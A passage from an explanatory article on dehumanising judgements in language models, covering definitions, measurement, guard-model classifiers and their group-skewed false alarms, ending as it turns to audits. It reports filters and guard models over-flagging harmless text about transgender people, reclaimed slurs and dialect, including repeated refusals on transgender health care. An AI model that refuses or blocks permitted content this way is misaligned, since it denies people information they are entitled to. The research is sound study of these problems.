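# Locating and Correcting Dehumanising Judgements and Harmful Values in Language Models

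## What a dehumanising judgement is and where in a language model it can arise

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots run on such models, and so do many tools that sort job applications, summarise case files or moderate comments. The models learn from text that people wrote, some of which expresses contempt for groups of people, and they reproduce some of that contempt. A chatbot may liken a group to animals, or a hiring tool may give an application a lower score when only the name on it has changed.

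A dehumanising judgement is a single output in which a model demeans or dehumanises people in its own voice. To dehumanise people is to deny them human qualities, for instance by likening them to vermin or machines, or by denying that they feel things or make decisions. To demean them is to present them as lower in status or less deserving of respect, which a speaker can do while granting that they are human. A harmful value is a pattern, stable across prompts, in which a model rates or treats some people as worth less than others. Psychologists, linguists and lawyers disagreed about several of these terms long before computer scientists adopted them, and they still do.

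### What words do, and what follows from them

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of how people do things by speaking. When someone at dinner asks, "Can you pass the salt?", Austin distinguishes the words and their order (locution), what the speaker does with them, here making a request (illocution), and what happens as a result, whether or not anyone passes the salt (perlocution).

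For a model, the behaviour is the illocution and the harm is the perlocution. On this account an output does representational harm when its effects include entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, meaning an ordering of people that gives some of them more power, status or resources than others. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are three behaviours with that effect. An invented town, Harnwick, will do for examples:

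- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and makes the trait a badge of belonging. "Harnwick people are stubborn" implies that an easygoing one is not quite the real thing. Flattering stereotypes count too.
- Demeaning also sets the group apart and lowers its standing, but no badge is involved: "Harnwick people are a mess."
- Erasure works through sameness. "Nobody is really from Harnwick, they're all just valley people" wipes out a distinction that matters to the people concerned.

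Corvi and colleagues treat dehumanising as one form of demeaning, alongside stigmatising, othering and reducing people to one feature. They count a sentence as dehumanising if it equates a group with children, animals, a disease or an object, attributes the characteristics of one of these to the group, or recommends or threatens treating the group like one of these. "They need to be disciplined" qualifies when said of adults because it recommends treating them like children, even though it mentions no animal and contains no insult.

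Distinguishing behaviour from effect is useful in practice because an audit of a model's outputs measures only behaviour. Some earlier lists of harms include people withdrawing from public debate, which is an effect. Measuring it would require studies of people over time.

The account also does not depend on whether the model "meant it". Many of Austin's successors defined what an utterance does by what the speaker intends. Corvi and colleagues do not attribute intentions to a model and instead locate the meaning in uptake, or how a human reader interprets the output by the ordinary conventions of language. They hold that entrenchment happens when the output is generated. But if meaning depends on a reader, it is unclear what happens when a model scores ten thousand applications and no one reads its remarks. For harms of that sort, where the output decides who gets what, they say instead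 that the output enacts a hierarchy.

### Two ways of denying humanity

The psychologist Nick Haslam thought most earlier theories were vague about what a speaker denies when denying someone's humanity. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "human". One covers refinement, self-control, moral sense and higher thought, which separate people from animals. The other covers traits that are typical of people whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. When Haslam's team asked participants to rate personality traits on both senses, the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

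Animalistic dehumanisation denies people the first set. The speaker presents them as coarse, driven by appetite or childlike, places them below others, and typically feels disgust or contempt. Most examples come from ethnic conflict. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies people the second set. It presents them as cold, passive and interchangeable, more like objects than animals, and the typical feeling is indifference. Haslam found this form mostly in writing about medicine and technology. A model that summarised a care home's records as an inventory problem, with residents as units to move, would be dehumanising them mechanistically even if it used no harsh words.

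Neither form requires hostility. In one experiment that Haslam describes, participants associated artists more readily with animals and businesspeople with automata, though neither group is a usual target of prejudice. Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues found that people grant the finer emotions more readily to their own group than to outsiders, an effect called infra-humanisation.

*A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) still treats the two forms as a central model, and notes that the most common measures are based on which human characteristics people grant or deny to a target. Researchers dispute whether those measures capture anything beyond dislike. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) gives its finding in its title, and *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* (2026)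 reports a null result for children judging gender-nonconforming peers. According to the theory, trait-based dehumanisation operates independently of prejudice. If the critics are right, much of what is called dehumanisation is ordinary negative opinion, and a study that finds a model rates a group low on "human" traits has to rule out that the model rates the group low on all desirable traits.

A second scheme from social psychology, the stereotype content model, rates groups on warmth (how friendly, sincere and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how capable, confident and independent it seems) rather than on humanness. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) explain the scheme and apply it to language models in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*. People tend to admire groups they rate high on both, pity those they see as warm but incompetent, and envy those they see as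 competent but cold. Groups rated low on both attract contempt and are more often the target of active harm, such as harassment, and passive harm, such as neglect. Because the two ratings are separate, the scheme can detect a stereotype that sounds kind, such as "sweet but hopeless", which rates a group high on warmth but still makes it an object of pity.

### Turning the components into numbers

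In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) used word choice to measure four psychological components of dehumanisation. They tested the measures on *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015.

The simplest measure of negative evaluation is the average pleasantness of the words in a paragraph that mentions the group, using a published list that scores 20,000 English words from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). But "A violently attacked B" gets a low score because its words are unpleasant, even though the writer may well sympathise with B. A second measure therefore uses a list of 900 verbs that scores the writer's likely attitude to each party. For "attack", the scores are −0.6 for the attacker and +0.23 for the victim.

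Denial of agency is measured with a similar verb list, which distinguishes subjects who act, such as someone who "searched", from those who don't, such as someone who "waited". The measure is the share of sentences in which the group is an active subject.

Newspapers rarely express moral disgust or the vermin metaphor outright, so the team used a different method to measure them. They trained a program that gives every word a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors for "rats", "fleas", "termites" and other such words into one vermin vector v, and compared it with the group's vector g by cosine similarity, g·v / (|g||v|), which approaches 1 as the angle between the two vectors shrinks to zero. They measured moral disgust the same way, using a dictionary of about thirty words and stems.

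A fifth component, psychological distance, means perceiving others as objects or as barely there. Mendelsohn and colleagues discuss it but do not measure it. They cite a survey in which respondents who read "homosexual rights" gave less support than those who read "gay and lesbian rights", which the survey researchers attributed to distancing.

These tools have two limitations. The word list is biased. Its human raters scored "gay" at 0.388 and "heterosexual" at 0.561, so the team had to remove such terms before scoring paragraphs. Cosine similarity describes a whole body of text, so it can show that a newspaper or ten thousand model outputs place a group near vermin, but not whether a particular sentence does.

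### Toxicity and hate speech are different things

Most automatic filters use the label "toxicity". The standard definition, from Google Jigsaw's comment-scoring tool Perspective, is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applied this definition to what models write, but warned that toxicity judgements depend on context and the rater's culture. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) still used it in prompts for AI labellers. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) points out that the definition concerns how something is said and its effect, not what is said. This makes the definition easy to apply in different settings, but a polite paragraph explaining that Harnwick residents needn't be consulted because choices only confuse them can pass as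 harmless, even though it denies a whole town the capacity to decide.

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of who they are. It adds that international law has no universal definition of hate speech. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes that human-rights practice often treats hate speech as a spectrum. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) treats toxicity as the wider category, since much rude language targets no group, but it also describes implicit hate speech, which discriminates without slurs or profanity and which detectors often miss.

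There is less agreement on how to classify dehumanisation. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification that lists it as one kind of hateful expression, alongside slurs and negative stereotypes. *Jagged Judges* (2026) puts it in a separate category from hate speech. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) describes it as an attitude that underlies some hate speech. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), dehumanisation always serves disparagement, the idea that a group is worth less, but disparagement does not always serve dehumanisation. This is compatible with Haslam's claim that dehumanisation does not require hostility, because one can consider people worth less without being angry at them.

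*Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (2024) measured the overlap between hate speech and "othering", language that casts a group as alien or threatening. In posts from the social network Gab, 87.4% of hate speech involved othering, but only 51.1% of othering posts counted as hate speech. Othering posts had an average toxicity of 0.81 when they contained explicit dehumanisation and 0.42 when they did not. A toxicity filter will therefore tend to catch explicit dehumanisation, such as comparisons to vermin, and miss much of the othering without it.

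People also find these boundaries hard to draw. Engelmann and colleagues had two annotators label 918 passages from political forums and film subtitles. The annotators' agreement was about 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Under the study's rules, a strongly negative remark about a group was also enough to count as dehumanising, but under the definitions above it would be demeaning. Readers therefore need to know the labelling rule to interpret a percentage of "dehumanising outputs".

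### One remark in four versions

A remark such as "people from Harnwick are sheep who can't think for themselves" is mild, but it uses an animal metaphor and denies their agency.

In the first version, a user asks what Harnwick is like, and the model answers, "People there are sheep. They follow whoever spoke last." Here the model makes a dehumanising judgement in its own voice.

In the second, the model writes, "The idea that Harnwick people are sheep doesn't survive a look at their council elections." The same words appear, but the model mentions them to reject them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply that rebuts it. The longest run of text shared by each pair averaged 3.44 words, so a filter that looks for phrases finds them in both the statement and the rebuttal.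 Quotation marks help little, because people arguing online often leave them out. GPT-4, now several generations old, misclassified a fifth of the rebuttals of hate speech as hate speech. In Corvi and colleagues' terms, the rebuttal activates the hierarchy by bringing up the group and its reputation, but it does not assert the ranking, justify it or tell anyone to act on it.

The third version is a short story in which a sour ferryman mutters that Harnwick folk are sheep, and the narrator only reports his claim. Annotation schemes treat reported claims inconsistently. Engelmann and colleagues excluded passages that retell an act of dehumanisation, yet about half of their sample is film dialogue, where a line can count as dehumanising even though a screenwriter wrote it for a villain. A model should probably write a bigoted ferryman when a user asks for one. The case is different if the model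 adds him unasked, or if the fool always comes from the same town across hundreds of stories.

In the fourth version, nobody mentions sheep. An employer has the model rank applicants for a post that calls for independent judgement. The model ranks those who list Harnwick's secondary school lower, with the comment "may need close supervision". This is covert bias, which appears only when something other than the group's name signals the group, whereas overt bias appears when the group is named. Reading the output won't reveal it, because no sentence names the group and each comment looks like a fair remark about one person. To detect it, one has to submit the same application twice, changing only the school, and compare the scores over many pairs.

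### How a model produces text

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. The numbers each layer computes are called activations. The numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Activations change with every prompt, but the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further.

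After its last layer, the model gives every token i in the vocabulary a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where T is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token.

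Suppose the text so far is "People from Harnwick are" and there are only three possible continuations: "friendly" with a score of 4, "stubborn" with 2 and "sheep" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. If a thousand users each sampled one continuation, most would not see "sheep", but about sixteen would.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch adjust the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. The resulting model can continue any kind of text, including an abusive forum thread. Developers then fine-tune it to answer questions by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Next, people, or other models following written rules, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This feedback can make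 the sheep remark rarer in ordinary chat without changing how the model ranks job applicants, if the raters never saw any rankings.

When the model is in use, the user's message is only part of its input. The operator of a service usually puts a system prompt before this message, with standing instructions about role and tone. Many services also run a search and paste in the pages it finds. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to give the parts different weight, but it has no mechanism that keeps them separate.

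### One bad output or a stable value

A screenshot of one answer proves little about a model's values, because even an answer with the 1.6% probability calculated above will reach some user every day. To attribute a harmful value to the model, we need to know how often it gives such answers about this group and about others. If "sheep" scores 0 for Harnwick and −3 for the next town, the probabilities are 1.6% and 0.08%, a twentyfold gap that no single answer would show. If the probability is 1.6% for both towns, the model sometimes insults towns in general, which is a different fault.

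The gap must also persist when the prompt is reworded. Ostrow and Lopez ran each of their rating prompts ten times for every group and attribute, and pooled two phrasings because small differences in wording can shift the answers. One of their three models, Gemini, refused about a third of the prompts until they switched off its safety settings, so what a user sees can differ considerably from what the weights would produce. The best evidence for a value is agreement between tasks, as when a model that calls the town sheepish in a survey also ranks its applicants lower and casts its people as fools in stories. "Value" here means such a pattern, whether or not the model believes or feels anything.

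### Where the cause can sit

A bad output can have its cause in several places, and each kind of correction reaches only some of them.

| Where the cause sits | What it might be in the Harnwick case | Correction that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Forum threads that mock the town; raters who rewarded jokes about it | Filter, relabel or add examples, then train again |
| Weights | A link between the town and docility, left behind by training | Fine-tuning, preference optimisation (making preferred answers likelier than rejected ones), weight editing |
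| Activations | A shift towards "not very capable" as the model reads the name of the school | Steering: changing the activations while the model runs |
| Prompt or retrieved text | An instruction to be sarcastic; a hostile page that the search brought in | Rewrite the instructions, screen the pages |

A guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or finished answers against a list of harms, is outside all four. It can stop the sheep remark from reaching anyone, but it doesn't correct the cause, and a politely worded ranking contains little that it would flag.

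More than one row can apply to the same judgement. Activations are computed from the weights and the input, so they are less an origin than a place to detect a judgement (for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations) and to intercept it. Retrieved text is the easiest cause to test for, by removing the hostile page and asking again. If the remark disappears, the page was necessary, though another model given the same page might not have repeated it. The effects of data and weights are harder to separate, because the data shaped the weights during training months earlier. Deleting a forum thread today changes nothing in a model already trained on it. Steering the activations takes effect at once but lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

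## Classifiers that flag and filter dehumanising text

The most direct way to stop demeaning or dehumanising text is to detect and remove it. Developers filter web pages this way before training a model on them, and chatbot operators filter users' messages and the model's answers. The filters used in all three cases are similar and make similar mistakes.

### From a text to a decision

The crudest filter is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed term, regardless of context. Developers still clean training data this way because it takes very little compute, even for billions of pages.

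A classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels. For a new text, the network computes a list of numbers h that summarises it, and then a single score s = w·h + b, where w and b are learned in training. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.7, and flags every text that scores above it.

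Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model to judge text, often against a written policy in its prompt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe how several of them work. With Google's ShieldGemma, the prompt contains the policy and the text and asks whether the text violates the policy. The program then compares the model's scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No":

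p = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

If "Yes" scores one point higher than "No", p is about 0.73, which counts as a violation at a threshold of 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe verdict and one or more of fourteen hazard categories. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", such as race or national origin. It is unclear whether a home town counts, so the category may or may not cover the remark that Harnwick people are sheep. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers and no category, so an operator has to guess why it flagged something.

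When the classifier flags an answer, the operator can withhold the answer, show a stock refusal, have the model try again, have a second model rewrite the passage, or send it to a human reviewer. Lowering the flagging threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of harmful texts that get through) but raises the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts flagged).

### Language models as detectors of dehumanisation

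Most filters look for toxicity or hate in general. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models could identify dehumanisation in particular. The results, revised in 2025, compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all now well behind the best models. The posts came from a collection designed to fool classifiers, which included 906 posts labelled "dehumanization", often because they likened a group to rats or insects.

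In one test, the team mixed the 906 posts with 906 others drawn at random from the collection, a little under half of them hateful. In the other, it mixed them with 906 posts expressing other kinds of hate, mostly derogation, which the collection defines as explicitly attacking, demeaning or insulting a group. Guessing would score 50% in either test. Some prompts gave no examples, while others gave five examples of dehumanising posts and asked the model to classify each case as blatant, subtle or no dehumanisation, sometimes with an explanation.

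| Model and prompt | Accuracy against mixed posts | Accuracy against other hate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no examples | 68.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude, five examples, only "blatant" counts | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Claude, the same with explanations | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| Claude, five examples, "subtle" counts too | 67.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen, five examples, only "blatant" counts | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral, no examples | 67.4% | 57.8% |
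| GPT-4.1 mini, no examples | 50.3% | 49.5% |

Claude's two best scores, 84.6% and 78.4%, come from different prompts. With the same prompt, it scores five to eight points lower on the harder test.

Error rates calculated from the published scores show that Claude wrongly flagged posts much more often than it missed dehumanising ones. In its best run on the mixed posts, it caught about 93% of the dehumanising posts and wrongly flagged about 24% of the rest. In its best run when the other posts were also hateful, it caught about 92% and wrongly flagged 35%. Without examples, it called 88% of the other hateful posts dehumanising. The model was good at recognising that a post was objectionable but poor at telling an insult from a denial of humanity. The examples helped mainly by making it more selective.

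The errors also varied with the target group. Mistral missed dehumanisation most often in posts about refugees and South Asians, and Claude in posts about immigrants and lesbians. False alarms outnumbered misses for most groups and were especially common in posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people. Claude mistook threats of violence and words such as "illegals" for dehumanisation, and a riddle that ranks a group below dogs in intelligence went undetected with some prompts. Saffari and colleagues also tried the word-based measures that Mendelsohn and colleagues had designed for newspapers, but none did better than 56% on single posts.

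Subtle dehumanisation is harder still to detect. For *Beyond the Explicit* (2025), Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues collected 16,000 English and German posts. At least three people labelled each one, using Haslam's distinction between animalistic and mechanistic forms and separating explicit from implicit cases. Standard toxicity classifiers did reasonably well on openly hostile comparisons, such as one between Indians and a virus, but tended to miss subtler ones, such as a joke that the family dogs must be Republicans because when one barks they all do. Fine-tuning on the new data helped a great deal. The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, reached an average F1 of 0.77, and one with 8 billion reached 0.76. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught; 1 is perfect.) But the labellers often disagreed, which limits how reliable a detector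 judged against their labels can be. In English, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39 for explicit dehumanisation and 0.29 for the implicit forms.

Both studies used posts written by people. A chatbot's demeaning remarks are likely to be more polite, and so closer to the implicit cases, where detectors do worst.

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

For almost a decade, researchers usually scored toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 223 papers that used it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. The rest studied online discussion or compared the service with other detectors.

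The problems began with the definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's published definition requires text to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions for labelling the training data required only one or the other. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

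The score was also hard to interpret. Jigsaw had normalised it against a set in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the comment had a 70% chance of being toxic on a real forum. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so a model's answer that turned contemptuous in its third paragraph could still receive a low score.

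Jigsaw retrained the system from time to time without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for language models to complete. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in a prominent toxicity ranking. Two papers published a year apart could therefore report different toxicity results for the same unchanged model.

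The deeper problem was that the evaluation was circular. Google, among others, removed text that Perspective flagged from training data, and researchers then scored models with Perspective. In Jigsaw's early tests, the service wrongly scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filters with a classifier that makes this error deletes many sentences that mention gay people, and a model trained on the remaining text may write fewer of them. The same classifier then gives that model a better score. The actual effect of the deletions on the model has to be measured separately, because this score can't detect such a loss.

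Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that later researchers can still make comparisons. They found no replacement with both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Guard models accept a written policy, which makes the definition visible but leaves it to whoever writes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues fairly add that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

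### Whose sentences the filters flag

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two trained classifiers. To compare groups, the team took the sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged and counted how often each system flagged those that mentioned a given identity.

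| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Organisations on different continents built these guard models from different lists of harms, yet the models are biased in the same direction. The slur list was slightly biased in the opposite direction for trans people because it contains no slurs for them. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions and 6.5% for Western Europe.

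A filter had already flagged every sentence in the pool, so these rates don't apply to ordinary text. They also don't show that the identity word caused the flag. If the web mentions Central American women mostly in sexual advertisements, a list of sexual terms will flag those sentences whatever the nationality. A rate above 95% seems more likely to come from one kind of page than from the identity word itself, though the audit doesn't separate the two. Either way, someone assembling training data would lose most of what the pool held about Central Americans.

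The team also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. Their reasons for keeping sentences included that they gave practical information, such as how a clinician examines a wart, expressed political opinions, or described people's own lives. These results are strong evidence that the systems and these readers use different standards. They are only weak evidence of the exact error rate on the web, because there were just two readers, their agreement was moderate, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

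Over-flagging did not buy complete coverage. MD-Judge found 2,948 sentences with problems of representation or toxicity that all four filters had passed.

### Changing only the group

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026) tested whether changing only the group named in a sentence changes a model's verdict. Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four recent models, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, judged every version.

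For each template t and group g, let e_tg be 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. The excess error of a group is the average, over all templates, of

e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th

which is the model's error for that group minus its mean error for the other six in the same sentence. A model that errs equally for everyone scores zero, however bad it is.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of at least 95% on the suite, which would normally be enough to recommend them. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 also missed statements about immigrants more often, by a smaller margin. The models' stated reasons also differed between groups. Hy4 described a statement of disgust at "women like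 you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. It gave contrasting reasons like these in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed a statement about women.

To try to reduce these gaps, Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and the model now cited that omission. Anyone writing a policy for a guard model should expect omissions from the list to matter, but should not count on listing a group to protect it.

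GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When only statements built from identical templates were compared, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's thirteen false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups.

Some of the over-flagging that Stranisci and colleagues measured may likewise come from the words that often appear around an identity term rather than from the term itself. However, the two studies tested different systems, and short artificial templates leave out much of what a web page contains.

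### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

A person's way of speaking can set off a filter even when they aren't discussing any group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence. In the best-known study, from 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Human labellers called a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the labels.

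Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, since members of a group use the word with affection or pride while outsiders use it as an insult. Chance and Chang tested four guard models, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts containing an anti-Black, an anti-gay or a misogynist slur, which members of the communities concerned had labelled. Agreement between the systems and the majority of labellers ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the anti-Black slur, on which nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three words. Its makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts like these, but platforms looking to replace Perspective may use it the same way.

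Telling the systems about reclamation had mixed results. Adding a line to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer reclaimed posts but became more likely to miss real attacks. Definitions made the labels from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 more accurate and those from Llama 3 less accurate.

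Some of this disagreement is among people. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who built the set of posts, report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that community members often disagreed about whether a use was reclaimed, with alpha between 0.05 and 0.18 depending on the word. A majority vote among people who agree so little is an unreliable standard, and no system could match it closely. Even so, Perspective erred in a consistent direction, in effect scoring every post as if an outsider had written it. Labellers were asked whether they would want a post reported if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For the anti-Black slur, Perspective's scores differed from the share of labellers who would report the post by 0.14 on average when they imagined an outsider, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

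### The case for filtering anyway

Leaving dehumanising text unfiltered also harms people. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook itself, which concluded that the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to detect content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. In both places, the people most at risk spoke languages that the systems handled badly.

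Human reviewers cannot read everything. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw quoted Cofina Media, a Portuguese publisher that had cut human moderation by 60% and reported better comments. A customer's endorsement in a press release is weak evidence that the comments improved, but the labour saving is plausible.

Filters have also improved. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested five open systems on cases in eleven languages. Some cases expressed hate without slurs or insults. Others were harmless but resembled hate, for example because they quoted it to object to it. In English, a word list missed 61% of the hateful cases and flagged 53% of the harmless ones, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 9% and flagged 26%. But the same model missed 63% of the hateful cases in Arabic and 77% in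 Hindi written in Latin letters.

Filtering a chatbot's answers is also easier to defend than filtering what people post. When a filter wrongly blocks an answer, the user usually just has to try again, whereas wrongly blocking a post silences its author. This argument is weaker when the errors are concentrated on one subject, because someone who asks about transgender health care and is refused every time can't get an answer by trying again.

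### When most flags are wrong

Even a filter with respectable error rates can produce mostly false alarms if dehumanising outputs are rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers, of which 100 are dehumanising. A filter that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 80 dehumanising answers and 1,998 others.

- Of the 100 dehumanising answers, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 99,900 harmless answers, it flags 1,998.

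That makes 2,078 flags, of which 80 are right, or just under 4%. In general, if π is the share of harmful outputs, r the share of them that the filter catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

On a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, the same filter would be right in about 98% of its flags. The difference comes entirely from the text being filtered. The 2% false-positive rate is optimistic compared with the tests above, in which Claude wrongly flagged 24% of difficult material, though ordinary answers should be much easier to classify.

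Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged answers. If a human reads each one, the filter has cut the number to read from 100,000 to about 2,000 while keeping four-fifths of the dehumanising answers. If the service blocks flagged answers automatically, 25 users lose a harmless answer for each dehumanising one it stops. An operator who reports the number of flags as the number of dehumanising outputs will overstate the problem about twentyfold.

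A second filter, applied only to the flagged answers, can remove some of the false flags, but real filters tend to make the same mistakes. If the second filter had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 64 true flags and about 40 false ones. In Wang and Song's study, all four models were wrong together on 26 test cases, nine and a half times as many as unrelated errors would produce. Most of these cases were insults aimed at an individual, which the models called hate speech and the benchmark did not.

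### What stays in the model

A filter on the output changes what users see but leaves the model's weights as they were. If a thousand users ask about Harnwick, the model that calls its people sheep in 1.6% of its answers will do so about sixteen times. A filter that catches 80% of these remarks will let about three through. The model still produces all sixteen, and users will see them all if the operator switches the filter off or someone runs the same weights without it. A detector that reads the model's activations might pick up the tendency before it reaches the text, but would not remove it either.

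The applicants from Harnwick's secondary school gain nothing at all, because the filter passes the comment about close supervision and the lower rank stands.

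## Audits of what models write about groups

A filter judges one text at a time, so it misses faults that show only across many texts. Suppose the hero is a fool in three-quarters of a model's stories about one town, but in only a quarter of its stories about another. A filter would pass every story because none is offensive on its own. Researchers use audits to look for such differences. They write a prompt with a blank for the group, fill it with each group in turn, give every version to several models, score the answers and compare the scores. Since nothing else in the prompt changes, a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the group's name.

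A prompt's wording can lead a model to produce a stereotype. Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, tested many wordings before choosing "Describe the personality of a [AGE]-year-old person".

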